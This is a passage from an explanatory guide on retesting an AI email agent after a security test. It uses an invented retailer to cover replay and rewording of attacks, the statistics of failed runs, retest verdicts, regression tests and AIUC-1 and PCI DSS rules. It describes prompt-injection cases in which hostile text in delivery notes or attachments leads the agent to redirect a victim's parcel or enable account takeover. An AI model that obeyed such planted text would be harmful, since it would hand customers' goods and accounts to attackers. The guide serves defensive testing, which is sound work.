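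A retest mostly covers known attacks. Testers who return to the toaster refund will learn nothing about attachments, which the original ten days barely covered. They could confirm every fix and still miss a worse weakness. PCI SSC says that a penetration test produces a list of weaknesses rather than a pass or fail, and that finding none usually reflects badly on the tester. The retailer therefore shouldn't present a successful retest as proof that the agent is secure.

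Known attacks deserve attention because the testers have already shown that they work, and a former employee or anyone else who has seen the report could try them at once. A retest can also cover the fix itself, which is new code that nobody has attacked before. Suppose the new ownership check compares customers' email addresses but ignores anything between a plus sign and the @, because some mail services let people add text there to make variants of one address. If another mail service treats those variants as separate mailboxes, two strangers who use it could look like the same customer, and either could refund the other's orders.

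## How to run the retest

Before the retest, the retailer's engineers should write a short description of each change, covering which component they changed, what cause they meant to remove, where else they looked for the same cause, and what they left unchanged. A tester who doesn't know how the new ownership check compares customers, for example, probably won't try email addresses with a plus sign in them. The testers then take seven steps.

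1. Read the description and, if possible, the changed code.
2. Confirm that the change is running wherever the agent runs.
3. Replay the original attack under the original conditions.
4. Try reworded versions of it.
5. Try other inputs that lead to the same action.
6. Send requests straight to the control that should stop the action, without the model.
7. Send ordinary requests and check that they still work.

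Take the redirected parcel. In the original test, hostile text in the delivery instructions made the agent send the victim's parcel to the attacker in 6 of 40 runs. Suppose the ownership check for address changes is running late, so in the meantime the engineers have put a filter on the delivery-instructions field and added a warning to the system prompt. (All results for this agent are still invented.)

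### Checking that the change is live

If an attack still works, the fix may be bad or somebody may have forgotten to install it. Some of the servers running the harness may have missed the update, or the gateway may still offer an old version of a tool. The easiest check is to have the harness log its code version and prompt version with every tool call, so the testers can read both in the retest logs. They should also compare these with the versions in production, because a successful retest in staging doesn't show that production is fixed if production runs an older version.

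Checking a version number doesn't prove that a fix works. In *Penetration Testing Remediation Verification*, the security firm HALOCK describes its service, in which testers retry the exploit under the original test conditions instead of only confirming that somebody changed a setting.

Something besides the fix, most likely the model, may have changed since the original test, so the testers should also run the attack on a copy of the system without the fix. The attack should still succeed there at roughly the old rate. If it doesn't, they can't conclude that the fix is what stops the attack in the repaired copy, and their test set-up may be broken.

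### Replays, rewordings and other inputs

The testers replay the original attack from its saved text and restore the starting state before each run. The attack fails in all 40 runs.

The testers then reword the attack. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs made inside a model, has a useful method for this. For each harmful prompt that once worked, it generates 19 variants with the same intent: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven changes to punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. It also adds ten harmless prompts to catch a repair that makes the model refuse too much. Some of these keep the structure of the original request but change its purpose. For the retailer, a harmless counterpart might be a delivery note that mentions a second order for a legitimate reason.

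Such variants stay close to the original, so the testers should also write a few attacks aimed at the new filter. In NIST's AgentDojo experiment, attacks written for a newer model succeeded far more often than the old ones, which is a good reason not to rely on replays. At the retailer, the attack succeeds in one of 20 reworded runs.

Where an attack is placed can matter more than how it is worded. *GitInject* (2026) tested two attacks on a coding agent, each with ten paraphrases. All 20 paraphrases worked when the researchers put them in a file of standing instructions for the agent, but none worked in the description of a proposed code change. A tester who tried only the description would have concluded that the agent was safe from both attacks. The check was small, with one model, one workflow and one run per paraphrase.

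At the retailer, the filter covers only the delivery instructions. The original report listed attachments as untested for this attack, so the testers now put the same text in an attachment. The agent redirects the parcel in 4 of 20 runs.

*PI-Hunter* (2026) automates this kind of search. When it finds an injection that works, it applies a quick mitigation and attacks the patched agent again, which forces the search towards other routes. The mitigations include adding the hostile instruction to a blacklist in the system prompt, and the researchers don't intend them as permanent defences. The retailer's warning in the system prompt is a similar change.

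AppSec Labs advises clients to "retest by class, not by ticket", which means looking for the same mistake elsewhere. For the retailer, this involves checking every tool that changes something.

### The control itself and ordinary requests

In the sixth step, the testers use the attacker's session to send the gateway an address change for the victim's order. The change goes through on the first attempt, so the cause is still there. If time is short, it makes sense to run this step first, because once a direct call succeeds, the testers can't mark the finding as fixed, and further emails only measure how well the mitigation works.

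The seventh step catches changes that stop the attack by breaking something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a PHP function that crashed on certain mixtures of input types. A patch that rejects such mixtures stops the crash and passes all of PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some of those mixtures, and only a new test by PHP's developers exposes the mistake.

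Le and colleagues argue that a patch like this is worse than none because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the retailer, which might reasonably refuse some genuine address changes for a week to avoid losing parcels, as long as it makes that choice knowingly.

OWASP AI Exchange calls these checks positive testing. The testers could send 20 genuine address changes, including some awkward ones, such as a gift order or a delivery note that asks the courier to try the neighbours.

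### What forty failures prove

The parcel attack originally worked 15% of the time, so a few failed replays prove very little. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, the chance that n independent runs all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds in 15% of runs, a tester who replays it five times has a 44% chance (0.85^5) of seeing it fail every time, even if nobody has fixed anything. With 40 runs, that chance falls to about 0.15% (0.85^40).

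Repeating a short test until it comes back clean makes the problem worse. The PCI Security Standards Council's older supplement, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, tells companies to correct the weakness and repeat the test "until the test is clean". That works for a missing password check. But if the retailer makes three useless changes to its prompt and the testers try five replays after each, there is an 83% chance that at least one set will be clean.

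Forty failures are good evidence that something changed, but not quite as good as the 0.15% figure implies, because that figure treats 15% as the exact original rate when it was estimated from only 40 runs. It is fairer to consider all 80 runs together. If nothing had changed, the six successes would have been equally likely to fall anywhere among the 80, and all six would land in the first 40 about 1.3% of the time.

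#### The highest rate that still fits

To find out how high the success rate could still be, the testers look for the value of p at which 40 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

After 40 straight failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 7.2%, because any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. At a 7.2% success rate, an attacker who tries 20 times still has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.072)^20).

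The testers need more runs to get a smaller upper bound on the attack's success rate. For an upper bound of p at 95% confidence, they need at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) runs, all without a success, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a bound of 1%, they need 299 runs.

| Runs, all failures | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 20 attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
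| 5 | 45% | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

If each run took two minutes (an invented figure), 299 runs would take about ten hours, so the testers could do them overnight. Nearly 3,000 runs would take more than four days, which is probably enough time for the engineers to write the ownership check.

Statistical software may give 8.8% instead of 7.2% for the same 40 runs, because a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the calculation above puts all 5% at the top. Either is acceptable if the report states which one the testers used. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies an exact interval of this kind to model output and notes that the bounds hold only at the chosen confidence level, so at 95% some will be wrong.

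#### A bound is not an estimate

The 7.2% figure is the highest rate that reasonably fits the results, and the true rate may be much lower. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons in a medical journal, points out that a small sample gives a higher upper limit without making the operation more dangerous. Likewise, a finding with 40 clean replays isn't necessarily riskier than one with 299.

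A manager may still want a best guess. One way to get it is to treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the 40 failed attempts. The average estimate is then 1 in 42, or 2.4%, and the chance that at least one of 20 new attempts succeeds is 33%, far below 78%.

However, the starting assumption makes a big difference. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that with no events in ten trials, starting assumptions that all sound neutral can put the 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%. They recommend using whatever is already known and being candid about the uncertainty. The retailer knows that this text fooled the model before and that the ownership check is still missing, so it has little reason to assume a very low rate. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) warn that after no events in one group of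 patients, three events in another group of the same size would be quite possible. Likewise, the next 40 hostile delivery notes could redirect three parcels.

#### What the runs have to be

The bound covers only the attacks the testers sampled. The attachment worked in 4 of 20 runs even though the original text failed 40 times.

Mixing several wordings doesn't solve this. If the testers had used ten wordings four times each and all 40 attacks had failed, the 7.2% bound would apply to the average success rate across the ten. For any one wording, four failures only show that its success rate is below 53%. That rate matters because an attacker who finds a wording that works will keep using it.

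Runs also have to be independent and complete. Twenty emails in one thread aren't 20 runs, since each reply affects the next. For this reason, *PACE* (2026), a study of permission controls for agents, groups related actions when it calculates uncertainty. It also reports the rate of technical failures, such as timeouts, separately, and removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed that way. If 6 of the retailer's 40 runs (15%) had timed out, only 34 would count and the bound would rise to 8.4%. With that many failures, it would be better to repair the set-up and start again.

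Leaks need particular care because a person or an automated scorer has to judge whether each reply gave away customer data. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that one automated test counted many refusals as successful attacks because they quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. Real successes should be rare after a fix. If they make up 2% of runs, only about 6% of flagged replies will be real successes, so a person has to read every flagged reply. Missed successes also raise the upper bound on the success rate. If a scorer that catches 90% of successes flags nothing in 40 runs, the bound is 8.0%, compared with 7.2% for a scorer that misses nothing.

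### A refund limit enforced in code

The testers can retest most of the refund-limit finding without this arithmetic. In the original test, the agent could refund $150 twice on one order without approval, and the payment key worked without the harness. The engineers have since written a small refund service, which is the only holder of a new payment key. It keeps a refund total for each order and sends any request that would take the total above $200 to a clerk. The testers try six cases.

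| Request | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| $200.00 on a $300 order | Paid |
| $200.01 on a $300 order | Waits for approval |
| $150, then $50, on a $300 order | Both paid |
| $150, then $50.01, on a $300 order | Second request waits |
| $150 twice on a $300 order, at the same moment | One paid, one waits |
| $240 with the old payment key, without the service | Refused |

All six outcomes are correct. The testers also read the code and the permission settings, and confirm that every refund passes through this one comparison and that no other program can use the new key.

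These checks are enough because the model can no longer affect the limit. The boundary cases catch the most likely programming mistakes, and reading the code covers the amounts that nobody tried. An attacker may still persuade the agent to issue a $150 refund, but that is outside the scope of this finding.

The fifth case is an exception because it depends on timing. During the original test, a similar pair of requests got past the payment system's own check in 3 of 20 attempts. Le and colleagues run each attack ten times to catch weaknesses like this, but ten runs are too few at that rate. The retailer's testers send 100 pairs instead, which puts the rate below about 3%. The code is a better reason for confidence, since the service locks the order's record before it checks the total.

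### Who should retest, and when

The original testers know how the agent failed and which near misses looked promising, so they can start the retest at once. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) assumes that the original tester will do it. Oneleet, which sells penetration tests, advises clients to fix findings quickly, partly because the tester is then more likely to remember them well.

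Testers who found one route tend to go back to it. Someone new might try attachments first because nobody had told them to focus on the delivery instructions. A good compromise is for an original tester to do the replays and direct calls while a colleague spends half a day trying to produce the forbidden outcome. The colleague should start with only the outcome and the description of the change, and read the old attacks afterwards. If the budget covers only one person, the original tester is the better choice, because a newcomer could spend most of a short retest learning how the agent works.

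The retailer can have each finding retested as soon as it is fixed, or have them all retested together once every fix is ready. HackerOne, a platform that arranges such tests, allows either during an agreed period. The account takeover retest shouldn't wait for the other fixes. But the retailer's findings involve the same prompt and gateway, so a later fix can undo an earlier one. After the last fix, the testers should repeat a short version of every retest on the final system.

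A long delay before the retest makes the comparison less useful. According to the Council's guidance, a long repair period may call for a new test, depending on how much has changed. Under the same guidance, all changes need retesting, and their risk determines whether the whole system does too. AWS similarly advises a full test after broad changes. If the retailer has replaced the model and added two tools since January, a retest of three old findings would leave most of the new agent untested.

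The contract should allow for more than one round of retesting. At AppSec Labs, 119 fixes needed two retests, 20 needed three, and a few needed up to ten. The buyer should also check what an "included" retest covers. The one described in the *Remediation Test Welcome Pack* from Volkis, a testing firm, covers only external weaknesses and those in internet-facing web applications, so a call to an internal gateway might fall outside it. The written permission to attack needs new dates, and suppliers that asked for notice of the first test may want notice of the retest.

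### Six verdicts

Some tracking systems have too few labels, or labels that are easy to misread. AWS's automated tester marks a retested finding as either active or resolved, and "resolved" means the tool couldn't reproduce the weakness. Data Theorem's *Status Definitions* lists four kinds of closed finding, two of which mean nobody has fixed the issue, so a manager who counts closed findings would include risks the company has merely accepted. Six verdicts should be enough for an agent.

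| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The cause is gone, the control holds when tested directly, and ordinary requests work |
| Mitigated | The cause remains, but the attack is clearly harder or does less damage |
| Partly fixed | The cause is gone from some routes or tools and remains in others |
| Not fixed | The attack works about as well as before |
| Not testable | The testers couldn't run a fair test, for a reason they state |
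| Risk accepted | A named manager has decided to live with the weakness |

The retailer decides the last verdict, and the testers only record it. The testers should also be cautious about calling a finding mitigated. If the parcel attack had succeeded in 4 of 40 replays after the fix, down from 6 before it, chance could easily explain the difference, and the verdict should be "not fixed".

The refund limit is fixed.

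The redirected parcel finding is rated "mitigated". The original attack text failed 40 times, but one rewording worked, the attachment worked in 4 of 20 runs, and the direct call succeeded. The rating can change to "fixed" once the ownership check is in place and the testers have tried and failed to get past it.

The account takeover is partly fixed. The engineers changed the address-change tool to reject the field for a new email address, so the direct call that used to take over the victim's account now fails. But the gateway still offers an older version of the tool, which the staff website uses, and that version accepts the field. The testers use it to take over the victim's account on their first attempt. Replaying the original email would have been a poor test of this repair, because the attack used to work in only 2 of 20 runs. At that rate, 20 replays would all fail about 12% of the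 time even if nothing had been fixed.

### New weaknesses found during the retest

While testing the refund service, a tester notices that one of its error messages contains the payment key. The leak has a different cause from any of the old findings, so it gets its own entry, severity and date. The refund limit finding stays marked "fixed", with a note pointing to the new one. The attachment attack, however, belongs with the redirected parcel finding, because it reaches the same missing ownership check by another route.

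The testers should report the exposed key the same day. They shouldn't spend the rest of the retest exploring it unless the retailer agrees, because they may run out of time to check the takeover. Reserving an hour or two for surprises usually leaves time for both.

GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing – What's New in the PCI DSS v4.0* advises companies to fix new weaknesses found in a follow-up test, but says the payment card standard doesn't require it and the next quarterly scan will probably find them anyway. This is one consultancy's reading, and its point about scans applies better to outdated software than to agents, because a scan is unlikely to notice a missing ownership check. The contract should require the testers to report new findings and the retailer to make someone responsible for each one.

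### The closing letter

At the end, the testers write a short letter that the retailer can keep as evidence. The Council's guidance suggests including a summary, the dates of both tests, the original findings and the retest results. For an agent, the letter should also give the versions, the number of runs and what the testers left out. The example letter here is invented.

> We tested the email agent from 12 to 23 January and retested three findings on 9 and 10 March. We worked in the staging copy and confirmed on 10 March that production ran the same model, prompt and code versions, which we list below. The refund limit is fixed. The refund service held or refused every request that should not have been paid automatically, and we read its code and found no other program that can use the payment key. The account takeover is partly fixed. The current address-change tool rejects the attack,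 but an older version still allows it. The redirected parcel is mitigated. The original attack failed in 40 of 40 runs, compared with 34 of 40 in January. For that attack, these results rule out a success rate above 7.2% with 95% confidence. The same text in an attachment succeeded in 4 of 20 runs. We found one new weakness and reported it separately. We did not retest stored notes or search the rest of the agent for new weaknesses.

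The testers don't write that the agent is secure, that it passed, or that it resists prompt injection, because they tested only three findings on two days. They also don't write "we confirmed that the attack no longer works" for the parcel finding, because 40 failed attempts aren't enough to confirm that.

The retailer's sales team may ask for a shorter version, such as "An independent firm has retested our high-risk findings." That statement would be true, but a customer would assume that the takeover no longer works. The testers should agree to a shorter letter only if it keeps the three verdicts.

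## How long a result holds and how an outsider should read it

The testers' closing letter lists the model, prompt and code versions they tested in January and March. Suppose the retailer in this invented example adds a gift-card tool in April. The letter is still accurate about the versions tested, but a different version of the agent now answers customers' emails.

### Changes that undo a result

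A new model version or a rewritten prompt can change the success rate of every attack that works through text, including attacks that failed in January. It can't loosen the $200 refund limit, because the refund service enforces that in code. Widening a permission doesn't change how easily the model is fooled, but a tool call that used to be refused may now go through. A new data source gives outsiders another place to put text, a new tool gives them another action to try to trigger, and a new approval rule changes how much they can take before a person reviews the activity.

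The retailer can use these differences to decide how much to test after each change.

| Change | What to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New greeting in the system prompt | Regression run | The rules and tools are the same, but small edits can still affect the model's responses |
| New refund rules in the system prompt | Regression run and a targeted human test of refunds | The model may now believe claims that it used to reject |
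| New model version | Regression run and a targeted human test of every text input | The testers wrote the saved attacks for the old model |
| Index of old customer emails | Targeted human test of planted text and of searches for other customers' emails | It adds a new input and a new store of personal data |
| Gift-card tool | Targeted human test, with direct calls and attacks through each text input | No saved test covers gift cards, which are easy to resell |
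| Payment key capped at $200 | Regression run, including ordinary refunds | A narrower permission opens no new route but may block genuine refunds |
| Order database login gains the right to edit orders | Regression run and a targeted human test by direct calls | Attacks that once only read data may now change it |
| Approval limit raised to $500 | Regression run with new boundary amounts and a targeted human test of refunds | Each successful attack can cost more, so the old severity ratings are too low |
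| Agent also answers the telephone and passes work to a second agent | Full new test | Callers need a different identity check, and the original scope had no other agents |
| No known change for a year | Full new test | Attackers have learned new methods, and the retailer may have missed a change |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents, gives a longer list of triggers in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list also includes changes to memory, logging, hosting and the kind of customers served. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the owner can show which parts the change doesn't affect. Most of the refund tests still stand if the gift-card tool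 has its own credential, but the testers need to repeat them if it shares the payment key.

It is better to compare each new version of the system prompt with the last tested version than with the one just before it, because small changes add up. If testers attacked version 14 and engineers then made 20 minor edits, no single edit will look important, but version 34 may have little in common with version 14.

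The retailer may not know about every change. A model provider can update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should choose a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one. It should also run its regression tests every night, even when its own engineers have changed nothing.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an open-source project for rerunning known attacks against an agent. A "harness" here is software that runs tests, not the software around the model. A team writes each attack as a scenario, and the software runs it against the agent, checks the outcome against a stated rule, and saves a trace of the run. Teams can set it to run whenever somebody changes the agent. The project is in OWASP's Incubator category, for early-stage work, and much of its description is still in the future tense. A retailer could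 get most of the benefit by writing a short script of its own.

For the redirected parcel, the stored test would do the following.

1. Create the attacker, the victim and their orders, in the same starting state every time.
2. Enter the saved hostile text at checkout and send the attacker's ordinary question.
3. Read the victim's order record. The run fails the test if the address has changed.
4. Send an address change for the victim's order straight to the gateway, which should refuse it.
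5. Send the same request for the attacker's own order, which should succeed.
6. Save every tool call and result.

The fifth step guards against a test that passes for the wrong reason. If an engineer renames the address-change tool, the gateway will refuse every request that uses the old name, and the fourth step will pass even if the ownership check is gone.

The rule in the third step can also be broader than the original finding. For example, "No address changes on an order outside the matched account" would catch a run in which the agent redirected a different customer's parcel.

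One run is enough for the direct calls, but attacks through the model need many runs and a sensible alarm threshold. Suppose a mitigated attack still works 5% of the time. If a single success in 20 runs triggers the alarm, it will go off on about 64% of nights when nothing has changed, and staff will soon ignore it. With 100 runs and a threshold of ten successes, false alarms fall to about 3% of nights. That test would catch a rise to 15% about 94% of the time, but it would miss a rise to 10% nearly half the time. Detecting small increases requires more runs or combining results from several nights.

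When every test passes, the retailer knows that the stored attacks still fail. It learns little about attacks with new wording, and nothing about gift cards until someone writes a test for them. Engineers who can read the saved emails may also adjust a filter until it catches only those emails. The testers should therefore withhold some variants from the engineers and run them at the next human test.

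### What PCI DSS and AIUC-1 require

PCI DSS requires internal and external penetration tests of systems in its scope at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to infrastructure or applications. Each company judges what is significant, but it must consider events such as new software in the card-data environment, changes to card-data flows, or a new supplier. Adding a tool that turns payment tokens back into card numbers would clearly count. Rewriting the system prompt doesn't fit the list well, though it could change what the agent does with those numbers.

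AIUC's voluntary standard, AIUC-1, covers agents specifically. Under requirement D004 of the July 2026 release, companies must appoint outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. The tests must cover unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope, which is close to the retailer's list of forbidden outcomes. Requirement B001 also calls for quarterly tests, for attacks such as prompt injection. The certificate lasts 12 months and remains valid only if the quarterly testing continues, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

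AIUC-1 sets a shorter interval between tests, but PCI DSS has the stronger rule about changes because it requires a new penetration test after any significant change. AIUC-1's requirement C002 asks for internal testing before a company deploys a change that needs formal approval, but the outside tests stay on a quarterly schedule. If the retailer added the gift-card tool the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before an outside tester attacked it.

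AIUC-1 also leaves companies to define which changes need approval. One of its examples is a change that moves performance on the company's tests by 10%. If that means ten percentage points, an attack's success rate could rise from 1% to 9% without needing approval. The retailer should set a much lower threshold for security tests than for measures like the share of complaints the agent resolves.

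#### Who runs AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The auditors assess the company's controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for instance, offers only the audit of operational controls. AIUC's account of its own scheme is a better source on this than Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, which says that the auditors are responsible for the testing. AIUC's staff also help the company close gaps in its controls before the tests, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman was the first authorised assessor, so it too earns money from the scheme.

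AIUC also has an insurance business. When it launched publicly, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that regulation was hard to get right, that AI companies were already retreating from voluntary promises, and that insurance offered a third way to encourage good behaviour. Citing media reports, Mindgard says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the claims are.

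Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. This incentive is real but limited. When an insured agent causes a loss, AIUC earns a smaller commission but doesn't pay the claim. Companies can also be certified without buying a policy, and if one of their agents fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer but it loses no insurance commission. Zeltser objects to the incentives and doesn't cite any certificate that AIUC should have refused.

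The gaps in coverage probably matter more to a buyer. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier chooses which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. A supplier could certify an agent that looks up orders and leave out the version that issues refunds. Zeltser wrote before the July 2026 release, but human approval for sensitive actions, such as a large refund, is still a supplemental control in that release. Mindgard, which sells testing software, found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test.

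AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and doesn't treat certification as a guarantee of safety. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

### Yearly human tests and nightly automated ones

If a change reopens an old weakness on a random day of the year, a yearly test would find it after six months on average, a quarterly test after about six weeks, and a nightly test by the next morning. The automated nightly test is therefore better for weaknesses that the retailer already knows about.

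That comparison assumes every test would detect the weakness. The nightly tests would never detect a flaw in the gift-card tool, because nobody has written a check for wrongly issued gift cards. An automated attacker has the same limit, since somebody has to specify which outcome it should aim for. In the original test, people had to work out that the address-change tool could lead to an account takeover.

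With continuous testing, the retailer also pays model fees for every run, and an engineer has to read the failures, repair broken tests and remove old ones. Mindgard recommends continuous testing between AIUC-1's quarterly tests. This may be good advice, but Mindgard sells a product that does it.

If the retailer can afford only one of the two, it should start with the human test, because the findings supply the first cases for the automated one. What it should spend on next depends on how often the agent changes. If the agent changes every week, a yearly human test alone is inadequate, and the retailer should add regression tests and half-day human tests of new tools. If the agent hardly changes, nightly automated runs mostly catch unannounced model updates, and weekly runs may be enough. In either case, a yearly human test is a sensible minimum for an agent that can pay out money.

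### A summary that says "no critical findings"

Suppose the retailer now wants to license its agent to smaller shops. One shop asks whether anyone has tested the agent, and the sales team sends this page.

> **Customer email agent: security summary, September 2026**
>
> An independent firm tested our AI agent this year with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and made no critical findings. We have fixed and retested all high-risk findings. We continue to test the agent every night.

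The retailer could defend every sentence. The shop should still ask about most of them.

**Which scale did the testers use?** The account takeover was High on Cobalt's scale but Critical on OWASP's, so a report using Cobalt's scale could truthfully say "no critical findings." The shop should ask for a list of all findings, with a sentence on what each would let an attacker do.

**Which version did they test, and with which tools?** The firm tested the January version, which had five tools. The agent now on sale has a sixth, a gift-card tool that the firm has never seen.

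**Which identities did the testers use?** The summary doesn't specify whether the testers attacked as ordinary customers, as staff, or as someone who can edit the agent's prompt. If the shop's staff will be able to edit the prompt, the shop needs to know whether the testers tried an account with that access.

**How many runs did each attack get?** Five thousand simulations could be 50 attacks repeated 100 times or 5,000 attacks tried once each, and a single failed try is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. The simulations may also have run against a copy of the agent with no payment tools. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, reports a similar total of 5,835 technical tests of its agents, across 14 risk categories, for their AIUC-1 certificate. A buyer can't tell from that total which tools the tests covered or how many attacks succeeded. Mindgard points out that a large number of scenarios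 helps only if they suit the agent's tools and permissions.

The testers attacked ten of the 16 pairs of input and outcome. Three of the six untested pairs involved attachments. If the shop's customers often send photographs or invoices, those three may matter more to the shop than anything in the report.

**Which fixes were retested, and by whom?** In March the firm judged one finding fixed, one partly fixed and one mitigated. It hasn't looked at the agent since then. The retailer's engineers later added the ownership check and switched off the old address-change tool, and they confirmed both repairs themselves. The "we" in the summary is accurate, but a reader will probably assume that the independent firm did the retesting.

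The shop needs the scope, the versions and dates, the findings with their retest verdicts, the list of untested areas and a log of later changes. The retailer can provide all of these without revealing a working attack. It has good reason to withhold the text of its attacks, but less reason to withhold a list of tools. If it does withhold that list, the shop should treat as untested any tool it can't confirm was tested.

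Even complete answers describe only the retailer's installation. The shop will connect the agent to its own order database, write its own refund rules and create its own credentials, and it could again give the payment key too many permissions. AIUC likewise tells banks that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that they have configured their own system properly. The shop should run direct calls against its own installation before customers use it. Until then, it could switch refunds off or limit them to $20.

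#### Certificates and audits

The same questions apply to a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of suppliers. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes the certificate as covering "a specific AI system or product", so a buyer has to find out whether that is the product it wants. Fin advises buyers to request the full report and check which version of AIUC-1 the auditors used, since AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Zeltser also advises asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

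An auditor can go further than a buyer by tracing individual cases through the retailer's records. In AIUC's example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for the settings that restrict the payment tool, the transaction limits, the log of tool calls, and the results of an outside test that attempted unauthorised actions. The retailer should also have a record of the finding, the repair, the retest and the remaining risk, with conditions for approval.

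At the retailer, the auditor could trace the redirected-parcel finding from the January report through the code change and retest to the version now running. They would see that the firm's last verdict was "mitigated" and that only the engineers have tested the later repair. The auditor could then pick a change from the log, such as the gift-card tool, and ask what tests the retailer ran before releasing it. The retailer would produce a regression run in which every test passed but none involved a gift card.
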